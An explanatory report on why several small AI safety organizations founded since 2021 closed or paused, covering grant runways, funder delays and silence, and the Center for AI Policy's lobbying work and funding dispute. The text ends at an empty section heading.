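# Why AI safety organizations founded since 2021 have closed, and how they wound down

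## What counts as a closure, and which organizations have closed

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it. Much of that work happens inside AI companies, universities and government institutes. Small independent organizations, often with only a handful of staff, also do it, and many of them have started since 2021. Some have since shut, paused or turned into something else. Their founders or staff usually announce this on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people in the field discuss its work, and readers question them in the comments. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of AI safety's donors come from it.) These posts and their comments are the main record of how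 such organizations end.

### What the organizations do

A research group produces papers, experiments and tests of AI models. METR, for instance, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Such groups' main costs are salaries and computing time, and they rely mostly on grants because few customers will buy their findings.

Field-building organizations bring people into AI safety or support those already in it. Arkose, a nonprofit, tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in safety research. Its staff wrote to between 200 and 500 of them a week, and 2.3% responded. *Arkose is Closing* reports that the staff held one-to-one calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls averaged 37 minutes and covered the catastrophic risks of AI, research directions close to the person's own expertise, and openings for jobs, funding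 or further study. Afterwards the staff could introduce the person to one of 41 advisers. AI Safety Support, another field-building organization, offered a wider range of services. In the comments under *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, users thanked it for free health coaching, a newsletter, an online chat community and a long page of links.

Advocacy groups try to influence lawmakers or the public. The Center for AI Policy, which described itself on its website as a small Washington team of former AI researchers and policy professionals, set out to persuade the US government to build what it called a "stop button for AI". Its founding announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, outlined a bill to create a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license advanced systems. The bill would also make developers strictly liable for extreme harms, meaning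 they would have to pay even without proof of carelessness, and create emergency powers to halt frontier development.

Startups try to earn money from a product that also serves safety. *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (Elverlin, 2023) describes one such attempt, AISafety.com. Elverlin and three colleagues planned to automate office processes for companies with GPT-3, an early large language model. In return they wanted data on how the model handled real business decisions, which they hoped would show the limits of its strategic reasoning. Coordinal Research, a later startup, built a platform for automating safety research. A researcher would ask it to replicate a published result with some change, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report.

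### Legal homes and sources of money

A new organization needs a legal entity that can receive money, sign contracts and employ people. Many founders set up their own nonprofit. In the United States, the tax category they choose limits what the nonprofit may do and who will give to it. A 501(c)(3) organization can take tax-deductible gifts but may do only a little lobbying. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts, and many foundations and workplace giving schemes will not or cannot fund it. The Center for AI Policy, whose sole purpose was to change federal law, chose the 501(c)(4) form and accepted a narrower pool of donors.

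A project can avoid the paperwork by working under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives its grants and employs its people. AI Safety Support Ltd, the Australian charity behind the field-building organization of the same name, supports several outside projects, and Ashgro's main business is fiscal sponsorship of AI safety projects. A sponsored project is not a separate legal entity, so when it stops, the sponsor closes an account and the founders have nothing to dissolve.

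Other founders register a company. Coordinal's two cofounders hesitated for months between a nonprofit and a business. Frustrated by grantmakers' slow replies and thinking investors might move faster, they incorporated in Delaware in 2025, with half the shares each. Their first $125,000 came through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which an investor pays at once but receives shares only at a later funding round. Its "most favoured nation" clause entitled the investor to any better terms that later investors obtained.

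Some projects are part of a larger organization. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that maintains LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related subjects. The offices had their own name, membership and public reputation, but no separate legal status.

Grants pay for most of the nonprofit work, and a few funders make most of the grants. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which opened in 2017, made grants to early projects that were often too small for the others. A grant normally covers a fixed period, so a young organization has to win its next grant before its current one runs out.

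An organization can also combine investment, grants and the founder's own savings. At AISafety.com, Elverlin put in 420,000 Danish kroner (about $55,000) and drew no salary, the LTFF added $50,000, and one client paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project. AISafety.com was legally a company, but much of its money came from a charitable fund and from a founder who was in effect donating his time.

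### The forms an ending takes

"Closure" here means the end of an organization's or project's work, whether or not the legal entity survives. The wind-down is the process of closing: paying debts, letting staff go, and passing on or archiving what they made.

Dissolution is the legal end of an organization. The clearest closures presumably lead to it, though founders seldom mention it. For example, Arkose's staff announced that they were "choosing to close down" and explained what would happen to their web pages, but did not say whether or when they would dissolve the nonprofit.

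A dormant organization stops its work but still exists as an entity. Coordinal's founder stopped work in 2026 and left the company in what he described as a hibernative state. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a much older organization that built forecasting software, is a comparable case. It had consisted mainly of one person for its last year. When he received an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, he published a post titled *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*.

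In a merger, two organizations combine under one board and one budget, and usually at least one of them drops its name. A two-person training programme that becomes a department of a larger charity has merged, even if its courses continue unchanged.

A handover is narrower, in that one organization passes a programme, fund or resource to another that keeps running it. The LTFF, again an older body, is a partial example. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they would distribute about $2.8 million, three-quarters of what remained, to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's remit. The last quarter, about $0.9 million, would go as a seed grant to a new AI safety fund at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and only this grant is a handover in the strict sense.

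When an organization changes purpose, the same entity does different work, often under the same name. AISafety.com stopped selling automation in April 2023, and Elverlin expected the company to make a "substantial pivot". The name now belongs to a free directory of courses, jobs, funders and events for people who want to work on AI safety. *AISafety.com resources for AI Safety* says the directory was built largely with volunteers and that Elverlin paid costs himself.

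An organization's ending often fits two of these descriptions at once. AI Safety Support is the clearest example. It used the words "shutting down" in the title of its announcement but "indefinite pause" in the text, because it might reopen, perhaps under someone else. The Australian charity kept supporting other people's projects. One programme had stopped within a legal entity that was still operating, so a reader who checked only the charity register would have seen no closure.

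The line between a pause and a closure is blurred for practical reasons. A company or charity can be worth keeping. Coordinal still had cloud-computing credits and a large body of code, and the terms of its SAFE still hold if the company starts up again. Founders may also be unsure of their plans when they write the announcement. Calling it a "pause" commits them to less than calling it a "closure", and nobody requires them to correct the word later.

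Parts of an organization can also outlive it, with or without a formal transfer. Arkose's staff expected their lists of papers, opportunities and researchers to stay online, with fewer updates. After AI Safety Support's announcement, one commenter pointed to Ashgro, a new project of its former head, and to AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that was taking on several of AI Safety Support's duties. People could still find some advice, but from a different organization with different staff, and no one had formally transferred anything.

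The Lightcone Offices are also hard to classify. Lightcone's team first meant to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley property, but then decided on a clean break and closed them. The team went on to run Lighthaven, a Berkeley event venue that charges for most of what it provides. Lighthaven has perhaps 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, whereas the offices gave more than 100 people more or less permanent access. Lighthaven resembles the offices, but renting out a venue is different from giving a hundred people a free place to work, so it makes sense to count the offices as closed.

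### The documented cases

The table lists five organizations or projects that began in 2021 or later and have since ended, and whose own people published an account of the ending. The start year is when the team began work, and the end year is when its main activity stopped, regardless of when the organization was registered or dissolved.

| Organization or project | Began | Ended | What it did | Form of ending |
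|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | August 2021 | March 2023 | Ran a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and related subjects | End of a project; the parent organization continues |
| AISafety.com (startup) | Autumn 2021 | April 2023 | Sold office automation in order to collect data for safety research | Change of purpose |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | 2025 | Pressed the US Congress for AI safety legislation | Closure of the whole organization |
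| Arkose | 2023 (first reported calls in December) | 2025 | Held one-to-one calls to draw machine-learning professionals into safety research | Closure of the whole organization; web resources stay online |
| Coordinal Research | 2025 | 2026 | Built software to automate AI safety research | Dormancy |

Some of the dates in the table need explanation. Lightcone's staff wrote in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that the project had run for a year and a half and that the offices would close at the end of March. Elverlin counted 18 months up to mid-April, which puts the start of his startup in autumn 2021. Arkose's staff gave dates for their calls but not for the founding, so preparatory work may have begun earlier than the table shows. Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote in a 2025 appeal that it would have to shut down unless new money arrived within 30 days,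 and it closed that year. Coordinal's founder began looking for a cofounder in late 2024, but the partnership that became the company dates from early 2025.

AI Safety Support is not in the table because its announcement gives no founding year, and the organization may have been founded before 2021. Its account of the closure is still unusually frank and directly relevant to how young organizations run out of money.

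All five lasted roughly one to two years. That range doesn't show how long safety organizations normally last, because the sample includes only those that were founded since 2021 and have already closed. None of them could have lasted more than about five years, and organizations that are still running, including any that will close later, are left out. The five also don't represent the field by type. They include two startups, an advocacy group, a field-building body and an office, but no nonprofit devoted purely to research.

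There are certainly more closures than these. *Map of AI Safety v2* explains that a popular online map of the field, hosted on the current AISafety.com, has a separate "graveyard" for discontinued projects, though directories of this kind tend to miss organizations that stop quietly. A graveyard entry also records only that a project ended, not how, so it can't replace an account by someone who was there.

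This report excludes safety teams inside large AI companies, because a company can disband one without any of the decisions about grants, staff and legal entities that an independent organization faces. The LTFF, QURI and RAISE (an early attempt to build an online course in AI safety) began before 2021, so they serve only as comparisons. The LTFF was also a grantmaker, so its end affected other organizations' income as well as its own work.

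## Running out of money while funders decide

A nonprofit that depends on grants can close even when its staff are doing good work and its funders think well of it, because its money can run out before they decide. AI Safety Support and Arkose both gave lack of money as a reason for closing. AI Safety Support never got an answer from the fund it was waiting for, while Arkose asked every major funder for a grant, received none, and seldom learned why.

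### How the months disappear

An organization's runway is its cash divided by its monthly spending. For example, a group with $180,000 in the bank that spends $30,000 a month has six months of runway. If a funder takes five months to decide, the group has to apply within the first month to get an answer before its money runs out. If it applies at the end of the second month, it will run out of money a month before the funder decides.

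Even that is optimistic, because grant money arrives some time after the decision. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 where several donors consider the same pool of applicants, gives its funders two months to pay once a round is final. With five months for a decision and two for payment, the group in the example would already be too late on the day it counted its cash. It also needs money in reserve for final salaries and bills in case it is turned down.

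Applying to funders one at a time makes the problem worse. If the first refuses after five months, the second has only four weeks to decide before the money runs out. Founders therefore tend to apply everywhere at once, which takes staff time. Cutting spending to $20,000 a month would stretch the same cash to nine months. But salaries are usually the main expense, so a cut of that size means losing perhaps a third of the staff, including people whose work the application describes. A late grant can't simply restart an organization, because, as one commenter said of AI Safety Support, people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on.

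Most applicants wait far less than five months. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. But a small number of applicants waited a very long time. The group in the example would easily survive a 29-day wait, but it can't know in advance how long it will wait.

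### When funders watch each other

Having several possible funders protects an organization less if they copy each other's decisions. Suppose three funders each have a 30% chance of saying yes. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which leaves about a 66% chance of at least one grant. If the second and third funders copy the first, that chance is only 30%.

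The average number of grants is 0.9 in both cases. But with copying, the organization gets either three grants or none, and it needs only one to survive. Partial copying does less harm. If the other two funders both copy the first funder half the time and both decide independently the other half, the chance of at least one grant is about 48%.

Funders have a reason to copy each other's refusals. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, written by an LTFF grantmaker, warns donors that if they hear of an unfunded project through the usual effective altruism channels, other grantmakers have quite likely already turned it down, sometimes for private reasons. The projects still looking for money are therefore worse than average. If the private reason was, say, dishonesty with an earlier grant, a new donor is right to be put off by the refusal. But in most LTFF refusals,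 the manager thought the likely results didn't justify the cost, and a second funder could reasonably disagree. A new donor usually can't tell which kind of refusal it was, or whether the other funders ever saw the application.

Silence is even harder to interpret than refusal, because a donor who is wrong about a fund's finances will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a donor believes half of a fund's applicants are good and half are doubtful. If the fund has plenty of money, it might leave only 10% of the good applicants undecided for months, because good cases are easy to approve, and 40% of the doubtful ones. An applicant who has waited that long then has a 20% chance of being good. If the fund is short of money, it still refuses weak applications but holds good ones back until donations come in, so it might leave 60% of the good applicants waiting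 and 40% of the doubtful ones. An applicant who has waited just as long then has a 60% chance of being good.

### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support ran out of money while its founder waited for a decision on his application to the LTFF. A few weeks before he announced the closure, he was talking to an individual donor who could have funded the organization for a whole year. By his account, the donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF still hadn't decided. The donor took the delay to mean that the fund's managers had concerns they hadn't shared, and assumed that the fund had enough money.

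A few days after the announcement, the founder learned that the LTFF had delayed its decision because it was low on funds. He reasoned that the managers would already have rejected his application if it had been below the fund's normal bar. If he had known about the shortage earlier, he could have told the donor, which he thought would have helped both the fund and his organization.

The donor is unnamed, so only the founder's account supports that part of the story. The LTFF's shortage is well documented, because its managers soon appealed to the public for money. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, published on 29 August 2023, Linch and calebp (2023) asked for donations to the LTFF and a sister fund. Linch wrote that the LTFF wanted to give away $1 million a month for six months and pay $200,000 of running costs, $6.2 million in all. It expected about $700,000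 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would add two dollars for each of those, bringing the total to $2.1 million and leaving the fund $4.1 million short.

The shortage had several causes. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and was replacing its fixed grants with the matching scheme. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, reported that donations from individuals had been falling for a year. Its managers attributed much of this to the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading donor, because other organizations now had funding gaps to fill too. The LTFF had raised its funding bar twice since November 2022 but was still granting more each month than it received. It had about $1.8 million in the bank, some of which the managers had already promised to applicants.

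The fund had more good applications than it could pay for. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, described "a bunch of grants in the pipeline" that the fund lacked only the money to make. Many of the applicants were recent graduates of a research training programme who needed a quick answer to continue their work. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had read, but the fund was on course to pay for far fewer.

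The shortage eased quickly once it was public. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer considered it very constrained for the next six months. This supports the founder's complaint, because a short message about the fund's finances would have taken little time and might have changed the donor's mind. The managers had neglected donors because they had too few people and spent their time reading applications.

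The message might not have saved AI Safety Support. When a commenter asked whether the cause was burnout or lack of funds, the founder said it was both. He had said in the announcement that he wasn't looking for money, and he later explained that even with full funding, he wouldn't want to be running the organization the next time it needed a grant. Another commenter insisted that lack of funding was the whole reason. The founder's account deserves more weight, but the two causes are hard to separate, since he described waiting so long that the money ran out and he gave up. A year's funding a few weeks earlier might at least have given him time to look for a successor.

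### Arkose

Over about a year, Arkose's staff applied to all the major funders interested in field-building and to several minor ones. With little money left and almost no feedback, they decided to close rather than reshape the programme in the hope of pleasing a funder.

*Arkose is Closing* gives more figures than most closing posts. It reports that 78% of those who gave feedback straight after a first call said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, or roughly 162 of the 311 people Arkose called, and about 126 of them reported acceleration. The true share among everyone called could therefore be anywhere from 41%, if the call accelerated nobody else's involvement, to 89%, if it accelerated everyone else's. People who found a call useful are probably more willing to give feedback, so the true share is likely to be below 78%, though nobody can say by how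 much.

A larger uncertainty is what participants meant by "accelerated". They answered minutes after a friendly conversation, when they might have felt encouraged or wanted to be polite, and they couldn't yet know whether they would change jobs or research topics. Many were probably interested already, since they had agreed to a call about AI risk, and some would have moved towards safety work without one. The figure shows that a good number of experienced professionals found the calls worthwhile, which matters because they are hard to reach, but it doesn't measure how many careers Arkose changed.

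Two other measures are slightly better evidence of whether the calls had an effect. After their calls, 114 people, or 37%, set themselves goals and agreed to let Arkose's staff check on their progress, which takes more commitment than ticking a box. Arkose also surveyed people six months later and posted a graph of the answers in the comments when a reader asked about career changes. These answers are better evidence than those given minutes after a call, but they are still self-reports without a comparison group. The staff declined to publish individual successes because they wanted to protect participants' privacy.

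About 2.3% of outreach messages got a response, which came to about 5 to 12 replies a week. Direct emails to people with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences produced 179 of the calls, a little over half. A low response rate is tolerable if messages take little effort to send and the few people who reply are valuable. It would matter if the messages annoyed the other 97.7%, but the response rate doesn't measure that.

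A funder would want to know how much Arkose spent for each additional person who moved into useful safety work. To estimate that, Arkose would have needed to publish its budget and compare the people it called with similar people it didn't. For example, it could have invited a random half of the names on its list and checked a year later what both groups were working on. Because so few people replied, the trial would have needed a very long list to detect an effect, and a small nonprofit applying for its next grant may not have had time to run it.

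When a commenter asked why funders had turned Arkose down, its staff said they had received very little feedback and often none. They suggested that funders might fear clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety, but stressed that this was only a guess. The calls may also have looked too expensive, or the funders may have had different reasons. Arkose's post contains no sign that the funders copied one another, but without explanations for the refusals, an outsider can't assume that each funder judged the work independently.

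### Why grantmakers are slow and explain little

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, its outgoing chair wrote that she thought it had not stayed fast and reliable under that load, especially with time-sensitive applications. In mid-2023 EA Funds had one full-time employee, and about five part-time managers with other jobs ran each of its funds.

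The LTFF deliberately used part-time managers. It wanted people who spent most of their week on safety research or policy to judge proposals for such work, because it thought they would judge them better than professional grantmakers would. But the managers had to fit applications around their own jobs. One critic wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise, and argued that busy managers lean on personal networks, which favours applicants they already know. Some grants were also slow for legal reasons, because paying an individual, a company or a project close to policy took the fund's parent charity more work than paying an ordinary nonprofit.

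Grantmakers give other reasons for saying little to the people they refuse. Linch, who joined the LTFF in 2022, argued that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time. He said that a few quick comments seldom improve an applicant's plans and can do harm, because applicants may give too much weight to comments from a funder. He also said that most rejections of projects within a fund's remit come from doubts about the applicant or their fit with the project, which are awkward to put in an email. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* adds that an assessment may contain information the fund can't share, and that publishing reasons for a refusal can look like an attack on someone with less power.

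In *Making it easier for decision-makers to give feedback*, an adviser to EA Funds recalls being desperate for feedback after early rejections, because without it they couldn't know what to do next. But the adviser now broadly agrees with Linch about the drawbacks of giving feedback.

Critics reply that silence also does harm. A rejected applicant will invent an explanation, and one commenter who had heard many such theories found most of them very cynical. Even brief feedback is useful, they argue, if it is better than what the applicant would otherwise believe. Arkose's guess about clumsy outreach was mild and sensible, but its staff had no way to test it, and neither will anyone who starts a similar project.

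*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* accepts that funders can't write to everyone individually and suggests that they share statistics instead. If a fund published how often it refused field-building proposals and on what broad grounds, an organization like Arkose could at least see whether the fund was reluctant to support field-building in general. EA Funds has considered a middle option, a dashboard that would show applicants high-level feedback without detailed comments.

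Linch gives strong reasons for a fund not to explain its judgments, but they are much weaker as reasons not to tell applicants where their applications stand. AI Safety Support's founder mainly asked for these status updates. He thought faster decisions would be welcome, but that better communication was easier to achieve, however long decisions took. A fund can tell applicants that it hasn't rejected them and is short of money without revealing anything private about them, and writing this takes no expertise. When the LTFF admitted a shortage, its donors gave more, although a fund might worry that such an admission would alarm them.

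### Early-stage money in late 2026

The field as a whole has far more money than it had in 2023. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving made $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025 and will make $1 billion in 2026. For 2026, it also projects $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which made no AI safety grants in 2025.

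Little of this money is meant for an organization seeking its first $25,000. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total was spread over 226 grants, according to the bulletin, an average of nearly $1.8 million each. Manifund, an open platform where individuals and appointed "regrantors" fund public proposals, made 234 grants with $6 million, about $26,000 each. The LTFF, which used to make small grants, is closing. Four funding sources are now meant at least partly for small or new projects.

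| Source | Money | What it funds | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million expected in the first round | Nonprofits, companies and individuals, at any size | About two months after a deadline; direct grants sooner |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start | New projects, typically $10,000–150,000 | No promised time yet |
| Manifund | About $6 million expected in 2026 | Public proposals of many kinds | Can be days |
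| BlueDot Impact | About $4 million expected in 2026 | New projects and individuals | Described as fast |

Lightcone Commons is the largest of the four. Habryka, who also heads Lightcone Infrastructure, launched it in 2026 to let donors share applications and costs. Donors can rank projects themselves or follow the rankings of evaluators they trust. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the rest. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, offered $10 million for the first round on condition that others gave another $10 million.

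Such a system could reduce the confusion that hurt AI Safety Support. Donors see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit, and they can check where everyone's money would go, so they have less need to guess why others are hesitating. No donor can veto another's grant. But sharing evaluations also makes them easier to copy. If most donors follow the same two or three evaluators, a low ranking from those evaluators will have the same effect as many donors refusing.

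The timetable is tight for an organization with six months' cash. First-round applications closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October. Anyone who applied a day late would hear around 23 January 2027, five months after applying. When a commenter complained about waits of two to five months, Habryka replied that later rounds would average about two months and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds, with decisions in two or three weeks. Lightcone Commons also lets donors give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them advances a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into that budget. These grants are the feature most likely to save an organization about to run out of money, but the platform offered only a limited number of them in the first round.

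The Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds' replacement for the LTFF, has a full-time head and was hiring a second full-time grantmaker when it launched in August 2026. The LTFF relied on part-timers. EA Funds argues that a large amount of philanthropic money is coming and that the field has too few organizations to use it, so someone must fund new ones now and accept that most will achieve little. The new fund's starting balance of about $1 million would cover only six or seven grants at the top of its usual range, or 40 of $25,000. Its managers declined to promise response times until they could meet them, and warned that the first months would be slower. They planned a first report with actual figures by the end of the year.

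Much of the expected money belongs to people at AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven cofounders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company matches employees' gifts of shares. Global health, animal welfare and other causes will compete with AI safety for these donations.

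Donations from Anthropic employees will also take time to arrive. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results, with later sales tied to plans fixed at least 30 days ahead. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An organization that had six months of cash when the shares began trading will run out in May 2027, about when those employees can give. Some of their gifts will go first into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can choose recipients later, and a small nonprofit can't pay salaries with that money until the fund grants it.

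## The Center for AI Policy and the dispute over its funding

Like Arkose, the Center for AI Policy closed after funders repeatedly turned it down. Arkose's staff never found out why, but the Center's staff learned some of the reasons and argued about them in public. Green-Lowe, its executive director, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for money in May 2025 and then wrote six more posts, mostly about what he thought was wrong with the field's spending. Later that year Tristan Williams, a research fellow at the Center, published a post-mortem, *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (Williams, 2025), and placed more of the blame on the Center than Green-Lowe had.

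### What the Center did

The Center began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Private donors and the Lightspeed Grants programme funded its start, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. The Center did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025, and Green-Lowe said it had about six staff on average over its life.

Its most ambitious product was a complete model bill that a congressional office could adopt or adapt. The staff published the first edition, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A second edition a year later relied less on a government agency and more on private auditors, in the hope of appealing to Republicans. Under this version, the developer of a frontier AI system would need an outside audit, and a small government office could block the system's release if it found the audit unsatisfactory. Operators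 of the largest data centres would have to check who their customers were. Wholesalers would have to report any quarter in which they sold 100 or more specialized AI chips, and groups of people could sue after an AI disaster that had cost them at least $1 billion.

Green-Lowe didn't expect Congress to pass the bill soon. He argued that public warnings about AI had frightened lawmakers in spring 2023, but the safety movement had no bill to give them. He wanted the Center to have a finished bill and the trust of congressional staffers before the next scare. In the meantime, the Center backed smaller measures, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

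Much of the Center staff's daily work was meeting with congressional staffers. They held 406 of these meetings in two years, the vast majority in the second year, according to Williams. They also ran eight briefings on subjects that already interested Congress, such as education and jobs, which reached more than 150 staffers. In February 2025 they brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour.

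Green-Lowe wrote that his staff met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. At four meetings a year with each person, all 406 meetings would cover only about 100 people even if they had taken place in a single year, and Congress has 535 member offices. His claim can be true only of a fairly small group of staffers who follow AI closely.

In three cases, congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power or to protect its officials' financial independence. None of those bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He kept the offices' names secret, as Washington custom requires, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. The Center publicly endorsed about a dozen other bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid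 Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Williams cited research finding that bills with more endorsements attract more co-sponsors, though popular bills may attract more of both.

Asked about the Center's impact, Williams said "we don't really know". He thought it had mainly been building relationships that would be useful later. That is a fair defence of an organization that lasted two years, but it makes useful groundwork hard to distinguish from meetings that offices took out of politeness. Green-Lowe acknowledged that congressional offices will give even an unwelcome group a meeting or two. His best evidence that the Center had got further is that several offices invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, though they had no need to. The staff submitted 15 proposals.

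### Thirty days of money

In his appeal, Green-Lowe put the Center's bare minimum budget at $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, with roughly 93% going to salaries and health insurance. The Center had $150,000 in the bank, enough to pay everyone until the end of May and then cover unused holiday pay and an orderly shutdown. He gave readers 30 days to respond. He set no overall target, but the budget implied that the Center needed $1.6 million for a year's work.

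The Center had also asked for $400,000 on Manifund for a three-month project on AI and chemical and biological weapons. The sum was almost exactly what the whole Center cost to run for three months. The proposal, *Support CAIP's 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk*, described a campaign of coalition building and advocacy for federal action. Manifund's *Biosecurity* page showed $100 raised. One reader of the May appeal donated $10,000, enough to run the Center for a little over two days.

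Raising money had seemed easy in 2024. Green-Lowe recalled that several donors wrote six-figure cheques that year after a half-hour video call. He estimated that hiring an employee took him about 80 hours, while raising the money for a year of that person's salary took about one. He made hiring decisions on that basis. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half, and eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy and the LTFF.

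He still had five possible funders, but nearly all of their money would come too late. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, would announce its decision in June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably wouldn't pay until September or October, and a third foundation hadn't yet agreed to accept an application. Even if all five gave about as much as he could reasonably hope for, the money would barely cover the rest of the year.

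If the Center had stayed at six people at the same average cost, it would have spent about $80,000 a month. That would have saved about $213,000 over the first four months of 2025, leaving it enough cash in early May to last until about mid-September. By then it would have known the Future of Life Institute's decision and been close to a possible payment from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Green-Lowe objected that a smaller team couldn't do the job. Two lobbyists already had to cover all of Congress, and when the Center had tried to do without a grassroots organizer or policy expert, congressional offices had asked questions that nobody could answer. Williams wasn't sure that slow growth had been the obvious choice, since few people would have predicted such a sudden change in donors' attitudes.

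### The case for advocacy over research

Green-Lowe argued in the rest of his series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that the field spends too much on research into AI policy and too little on persuading lawmakers to adopt it. He wrote that good proposals don't spread on their own, and that someone has to turn a paper into legal text, find a sponsor and keep reminding busy people that it exists. He estimated that an ordinary congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. He also listed "orphaned" policies, ideas that researchers had published but nobody had drafted in detail or promoted.

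He chose Congress because he thought only Congress could overrule the largest AI companies in a way that would last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's order on AI, and the federal government can override a state law, but Congress seldom repeals its own laws.

He counted three AI governance researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. Williams put the current ratio nearer five to one, or thirteen to one with technical researchers included. These figures depend on who counts as a researcher and who as an advocate. Some staff at two research organizations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also work with policymakers, and Williams acknowledged that he might be misjudging how closely.

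The ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't show what the balance should be, since one good advocate might be enough to promote the work of ten researchers. Donors need to know whether the next $100,000 would do more good if spent on research or on advocacy, and the orphaned policies are better evidence on that than the ratio. If sound proposals are unused because no one is promoting them to Congress, another advocate is worth more than another paper. But they may be unused because Congress doesn't want them, in which case more advocates would have little effect for now. Green-Lowe's own description of a Congress that passed almost nothing is consistent with both explanations.

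### Doubts about the Center itself

Williams gave three possible reasons why the Center's funding had stopped: the Center wasn't very effective, funders set the bar for advocacy too high, and the funding system favours research. He thought the truth was some mixture of these. While he was writing, several people who knew the funding world persuaded him that the Center's own mistakes had mattered more than he had believed.

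They mentioned hiring too fast more than any other mistake. Some employees didn't suit their roles, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganization helped but left some people in jobs that didn't match their background. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and Williams thought this had contributed to two members of the founding team leaving early. One person who left told him that they had become less hopeful about passing major laws within a few years, weren't excited about the team, and didn't think advocacy suited them.

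The best-known person to leave was Thomas Larsen, the cofounder and first chief executive, who departed in spring 2024. Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that the Center could succeed before superintelligent AI arrived. One reader of the appeal guessed that donors had given so readily at first because they knew and trusted Larsen. Green-Lowe agreed that funders had given far too much weight to his departure.

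The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Donors were still generous in 2024, and most of the refusals came in 2025. A delay is plausible, since a funder who has lost confidence may wait and not renew a grant. But the LTFF had already rejected the Center in March 2024, around the time Larsen left, so at least one major funder was unconvinced while others were still giving.

The fullest explanation from a funder is an email from Open Philanthropy, which Green-Lowe later published. Open Philanthropy's staff praised the Center's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes". They found its lobbying record better than they had first thought, but still too weak to justify a grant. That is a serious criticism of a lobbying group, and it differs from the lack of technical expertise that Williams described. A manager at the LTFF worried instead that the Center might make its warnings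 about human extinction less clear in order to win influence. Green-Lowe replied by citing three articles in which the Center had stated those warnings plainly.

These objections don't all concern the same fault, and some funders may have adopted their doubts from others. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the Center that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Williams also described the Center's failings, although he had worked there and wanted more money for advocacy, which gave him reason to play them down. He was not closely involved in the fundraising, however, and knew the funders' reasoning mostly at second hand.

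He added that nobody he had consulted thought the Center had done more harm than good. This is weak evidence, because few people who thought so would tell someone who had just lost his job there.

### The bar for advocacy

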